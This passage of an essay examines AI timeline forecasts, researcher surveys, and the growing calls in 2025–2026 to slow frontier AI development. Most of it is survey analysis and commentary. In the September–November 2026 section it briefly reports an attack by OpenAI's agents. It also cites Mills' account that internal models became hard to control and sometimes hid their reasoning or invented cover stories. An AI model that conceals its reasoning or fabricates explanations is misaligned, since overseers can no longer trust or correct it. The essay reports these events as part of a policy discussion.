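Here p is the chance of an early arrival. With Ord's 20% chance within five years, early effort has to do more than four times as much good if AI arrives early as late effort would if AI arrives late. At 50%, any advantage is enough. The requirement also falls if early work would still be useful after a late arrival. If it would do half as much good as late effort in that case, the required ratio falls from four to two. Logging how companies use their chips would probably meet this requirement easily, since a treaty in 2035 would need similar records. A campaign that staked its reputation on superintelligence arriving in 2027 might do harm if it hadn't arrived by 2028.

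This argument applies only to the next person or dollar, because each additional person working on early arrival adds less than the one before. Ord therefore wants a community to cover the whole range of possible arrival dates while individuals specialise. He worries that people working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and started betting on it.

The research organisation RAND also recommends keeping options open. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the United States to invest in emergency plans, technology for verifying agreements, and ways to track computing power. RAND wants to secure American advantage as well as humanity's survival, so its strategy would prepare the country to slow down without committing it to do so.

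Mowshowitz sets two tests for any plan: it should take effect in time if the crucial events come in 2027, and it shouldn't fail if they come later. SB 27 does poorly on the first test because its independent checks would start too late. An emergency pause with no treaty to follow it could fail the second.

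## How do people who work on AI receive these views?

In 2022, even people who feared that AI could kill everyone seldom talked about slowing it down. By September 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies had publicly agreed that AI development should slow down. Opinions about timelines still differ by workplace. A forecast of twenty years is unremarkable in a university computer science department, but it is considered sceptical in the San Francisco circles where many laboratory employees and safety researchers spend their time.

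Much of the evidence about these attitudes consists of essays, petitions and anonymous quotations. Surveys are a better guide to what researchers in general think, but the two largest that asked about the pace of progress date from 2023 and 2024, before most of the events that changed people's minds.

### Surveys on the pace of progress

In October 2023, AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that they split almost evenly over whether progress should be faster or slower. University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, and Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports their views on the speed of AI development. *What are AI researchers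 worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the UCL results and cites a smaller survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

| Date | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Should progress be faster or slower than now? | About 35% slower, about 35% faster, 27% the same |
| June–July 2024 | 4,260 researchers | Should AI be developed "as quickly as possible"? | About 40% no, 29% yes |
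| Published in 2025 | 475 AAAI members | Which should come first, an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the direct pursuit of AGI? | 77% the balance, 23% AGI |

In 2023, about three times as many people wanted "much faster" progress (15.6%) as wanted "much slower" progress (about 5%). Researchers look more cautious in their answers to the UCL question, but someone happy with the current pace could also object to developing AI as quickly as possible, so the 40% who objected can't all be counted as favouring a slowdown.

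O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as if they could predict the future, and point out that its organiser focuses on existential risk. The first criticism hardly applies to the question about pace, which asked researchers what they preferred. If the organiser's focus had biased the answers, they would presumably have favoured slower progress, but they did not.

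In the UCL sample, the 51% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than the rest to want AI as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%). Believing in AGI evidently makes some researchers eager for AI and others worried about it, so a researcher's timeline is a poor guide to what they think about slowing down.

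Only 3% of the whole UCL sample named existential risk as their biggest worry, and another 4% named alignment and control. Misuse, misinformation and jobs were all more common answers. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices. But in the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both results can be right, because a person can believe in a 10% risk of extinction and still worry more about misinformation. Only about 1.6% of the UCL sample worried most that AI was developing too fast, and 1.0% that progress might stall.

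The UCL team invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4% of them. Of those respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are mostly about academics. The people who answered may also have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

Safety researchers are a small group whose opinions are very different from those of other AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, who rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, while academics and engineers both averaged more than 3. Some of the disagreement about pace comes from whether people believe they can always turn AI off, since those who do have much less reason to wait. People who wanted to develop AGI soon tended to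 agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs" if they behave badly, with an average of 3.4, while those who thought nobody should ever build AGI averaged 1.8.

The American public is less divided than the researchers. In February 2026, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. AI researchers might answer differently now than they did in 2023, but the surveys of them cited above were all done before AI began to speed up AI research.

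### How people receive longer timelines

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that his timelines were five to ten times as pessimistic as what people would hear at a San Francisco AI house party, but still optimistic compared with those of a rising number of sceptics. Karpathy thought AGI was about a decade away, so if he meant the ratio literally, the partygoers expected it in one or two years. This is one person's impression, but many people with ten-year timelines would recognise the awkward position between the two groups.

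Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, complained in June 2026 that "taking AGI seriously" had become a test of whether a person was serious. Such a test can easily confuse thinking hard about AGI with expecting it soon. Someone who thinks hard about AGI for years and concludes that it is twenty years away has taken it more seriously than someone who picked up a date of 2027 from friends.

The best evidence about these attitudes comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger held in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and other organisations (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to tell which new ideas are worth pursuing.

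The two groups also described opposite social pressures, which make it easier to argue for long timelines in some places than in others. At the companies, leaders encouraged staff to discuss whether AI might start to improve itself explosively. In academia, a PhD student said, anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a laboratory researcher thought academics feared losing funding. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another professor, from China, said people there mostly considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were more interested in making money from applications.

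These interviews can't show how common each attitude is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part were recruited through professional connections or other participants' recommendations. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the transcripts by position for the comparison between groups.

O'Donovan and colleagues had expected the people closest to AI to be the least certain about it, as sociologists have often found with other technologies. Among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, those closest to the best models seemed the most confident. But some researchers in industry are sceptical. In the UCL survey, 7% of researchers at companies named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 4% of those elsewhere.

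Some of the criticism comes from people who take short timelines seriously. Tadepalli calls recent changes in forecasts "suspiciously asymmetric", meaning that people readily move their dates earlier but are reluctant to move them later. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, some people posted about feeling physically ill. Lifland and colleagues released their new forecast five days after the assessment, noting that they wanted to publish quickly and might have made some errors.

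The charge is too strong as a general claim about this community. Most of the forecasters whom FutureSearch tracked moved to later dates during 2025. In August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours by then, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jumps. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* went further and expected Anthropic's prediction to prove clearly wrong. Redwood is a safety organisation, so it could hardly have disagreed so openly if everyone in AI safety had to endorse the earliest predicted date. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to *AI 2027*, also still holds that a takeoff driven by AI research would take much longer than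 in the scenario.

Tadepalli could still be right about November 2026. OpenAI's survey came out less than two weeks after METR's assessment and suggested that newer models made the company's researchers only modestly faster. A good test will be whether forecasters who moved their dates because of the assessment give the survey similar attention in their next updates.

The philosopher Dan Williams defends a more limited scepticism in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He rejects the idea that AI is just fancy autocomplete, and sees no reason in principle why machines couldn't do whatever people can. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive and transform the world within a few years, partly because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he knows of no decisive argument against it. The arguments he finds strongest suggest only that AI will improve more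 slowly or unevenly than believers expect, and even a sceptic who accepts them has to plan for being wrong.

Williams also admits that the people he affectionately calls crazy have recently forecast better than many of their critics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This record is a fair reason to listen less to people who keep saying that AI is about to stop improving. It is a weaker reason to dismiss Williams, because he expects AI's abilities to keep improving and mostly doubts how quickly they will change everything else.

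### From taboo to public statement

When Grace asked people in 2022 why they weren't trying to slow AI down, some gave strategic reasons, such as the fear that less careful developers would win a race. Others had more personal reasons. Safety researchers were friends with the people building AI, and campaigning against their work felt like a betrayal. Those friendships also seemed useful for making sure that laboratories took safety seriously. People who loved technology hated to look like Luddites. Some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, and some found it fascinating to work out how to build a mind.

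Grace thought the subject of slowing down AI had been almost taboo. She also suspected that the phrase "slowing down AI" made people imagine sabotage or terrorism, when it could mean something as mundane as persuading laboratories to agree on when to delay a release. She was describing her own part of the AI safety community and said others might have had different experiences.

The taboo didn't last long. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Thousands of researchers signed it or similar letters that year. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a hostile response from researchers who study AI's present-day harms. They objected that the letters neglected those harms, and some called the signatories "doomers" or "X-riskers". Others accused prominent signatories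 of trying to shut out competitors.

People who wanted AI to develop faster had their own insult, "decel", short for decelerationist. It was popular in effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as quickly as possible. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto arguing that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that this was a form of murder. Supporters of a pause were therefore under attack from two groups with little in common, one that thought they worried about the wrong harms and another that thought they would delay enormous benefits.

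In a survey of 327 computational linguists in late 2022, 36% already agreed that AI could plausibly cause a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. The insults were probably effective because they made a common worry seem like the mark of a certain type of person. Nobody seems to have measured whether people lost jobs, funding or collaborators because they were called doomers, so the harm to their reputations may have been mostly unpleasantness online.

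At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they would prefer a slower pace of AI development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). That is a fairly comfortable position for a company, because it can say it favors slowing down without having to do so.

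In July, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement warns that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and says competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It had 1,134 signatures on its first day and eventually 1,386, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

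The more than a thousand employees who signed the statement asked only for help in developing tools to pace AI, not for an immediate slowdown, so their signatures don't show that they wanted one. The signatures also can't show what share of the companies' staff agreed with even this modest request.

The comments some signatories added are more revealing. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no company would leave on its own. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote more mildly that people should develop AI responsibly and thoughtfully. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

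Schulman's reason may help explain why opinion seemed to change so suddenly. If many employees would like the option to slow down but each thinks their colleagues would disapprove, they will all keep quiet. When they see a public list of names, they learn that others share their view. More people will then speak up, even if nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

Some signatories were still cautious about being named. Of the first 1,134, nearly a quarter (267) were anonymous. They may have feared their employers or colleagues, although the two companies most associated with the statement had endorsed it. They could also have had ordinary reasons for privacy.

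### September to November 2026

The mood changed faster in September, after the attack by OpenAI's agents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an existential debate inside the company over how far and how fast to go. Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) reports that an Anthropic employee resigned the same week and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, then estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause a mass extinction by the end of the decade.

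Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development on 12 September, and his two best-known competitors responded within hours. Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*, reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that he agreed and that pacing had been "a primary topic" of recent discussions there. Brewster (2026) reports that Elon Musk's entire reply was the title of the article, *'Dario is right'*.

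Neither Altman nor Musk accepted a specific limit on his company's progress. Altman's one promise that outsiders can check was to accept embedded evaluators at OpenAI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI三大死敌罕见联手！马斯克、Aaltman支持Anthropic CEO“全球放缓AI”呼吁* (2026) also reports that Altman said OpenAI might not go public in 2026 because of the safety situation. Musk committed to nothing, but his reply would have been surprising from the head of a rival AI company even a year earlier.

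Two months later, some employees thought their leaders weren't going far enough. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

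OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said its responsibility starts in training and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The most worried employees have the most reason to talk to a journalist, so two dozen sources are enough to show that these fears exist at both companies but not that most employees share them. The sources also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted companies to keep their best models for internal use, which would slow deployment but might not slow research at all. Other researchers already feared that outcome. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed a year earlier, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research models for themselves, and many worried that progress would then accelerate out of public view. Anthropic's spokesperson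 similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Asking employees what they are prepared to do would be a better measure of their opinions. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes surveying frontier laboratory staff on whether they would publicly sign some version of a conditional pledge to stop work together. The condition matters because someone who would never strike alone might strike if half of their colleagues did too. If a thousand people agreed to such a pledge, that would be much stronger evidence of support for slowing down than the July statement, which required very little of most signatories.

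### Why might colleagues come to agree?

People on every side of this debate suspect the others of believing what suits them. They attribute the others' views to jobs, shares, friendships, deference to respected figures, and the fear of seeming naive. Some of these explanations have much better evidence than others.

The link between people's jobs and their views is at least partly real, because people choose where to work. Researchers at the laboratories told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often left academia to work there. A laboratory could therefore be full of people with short timelines without anyone having changed their mind to fit in. Similarly, when an employee resigns because they think development is too dangerous, the average level of worry among staff falls slightly, even though nobody who stayed has become less worried.

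There is little direct evidence on whether owning shares affects what AI company employees believe. More sceptical researchers told Field and colleagues that laboratories have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. This is plausible for what companies announce, but it doesn't show that employees privately believe something false. Testing that would require comparing the forecasts of people who own shares with those of similar people who don't. Employees who own shares have a reason to tell investors that AI will soon do everything, but also a reason to oppose a slowdown that might reduce the company's revenue. Financial interest is therefore a better explanation for short timelines at AI companies than for their employees' growing support for slowing down.

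The most striking evidence that friendship influences forecasts comes from a participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online dialogue. He said that his median date for superintelligence was decades away if he had been talking to certain friends, and less than ten years away if he had been talking to Daniel Kokotajlo. If he had only been learning good arguments from his friends, his forecast should have settled once he had heard both sides. A forecast that keeps moving back and forth has more to do with whose arguments are fresh in his mind. He noticed and admitted this, which many people in his position probably don't, but he is only one person.

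Deference to other people's forecasts is easy to find because people are often open about it. Valentine's own forecast is less extreme than Christiano's, but Valentine considers Christiano's plausible for someone who has read more about the subject. Trusting people who know more is sensible, but if ten people adopt Christiano's estimate, the eleven forecasts represent only one person's opinion.

Valentine also describes a pressure in the opposite direction. On LessWrong, people take part by offering a unique perspective, so those who agree with the usual view tend to stay quiet. Valentine thinks this makes the forum's discussions much more diverse than the actual beliefs of its smartest members. An outsider who reads the forum might overestimate how much its members disagree.

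The fear of seeming naive has the best evidence, though mostly in academia, where researchers described it to Field and colleagues. Something similar may happen in laboratories for a different reason. One researcher said that people there remember all the arguments that progress would stall, and that these "just turned out to be false". A new employee who repeats one of those arguments will therefore sound naive, even if it is now correct.

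Social pressure may not be the main reason colleagues agree. Laboratory employees work with unreleased models every day, so they also share evidence that outsiders lack, and people with the same evidence should reach similar conclusions. The four former laboratory researchers in the interviews had mixed views about how clear the path to automated research was. They may have felt freer to disagree after leaving, but they may also have left because they disagreed, or they may now know less about what the newest models can do.

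Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same people for forecasts before and after they join a laboratory, and by comparing employees' public forecasts with their anonymous ones. If fear of colleagues matters a lot, the anonymous forecasts should be much more varied. If they are about as varied as the public ones, shared evidence, selection or deference would be a better explanation.

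### Do laboratories want to slow down for selfish reasons?

Critics of the 2023 letters suspected that company leaders wanted rules to keep competitors out. Others pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused their own work at any time. Karpf made a similar accusation more recently, arguing that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 policy experts about AI's future in 2026, they also named regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the bodies meant to regulate them, as one of their top worries. Almost 70% expected frontier laboratories to be the most powerful organisations other than governments by 2035.

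The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, but it doesn't explain everything. A plan designed only to protect Anthropic's lead should have annoyed OpenAI and Musk, who are trying to overtake it. They might still have welcomed it if they expected the rules to protect all three from smaller companies. Self-interest is an even worse explanation for what the employees told Mills, since many feared that their own executives would put profits before safety. Frightening stories about unreleased models advertise the models' power, but they also give regulators a reason to block them.

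How a company responds to specific rules is better evidence of its motives than whether it supports slowing down in general. The largest companies could most easily afford expensive testing requirements for every developer, so they might support them from either motive. California's SB 27, by contrast, would apply only to the largest developers, leaving smaller rivals free to catch up. A large laboratory could have honest objections to the bill. But if it opposed every limit that would burden it more than its competitors, and supported only those that would burden it less, the critics would have a much stronger case.
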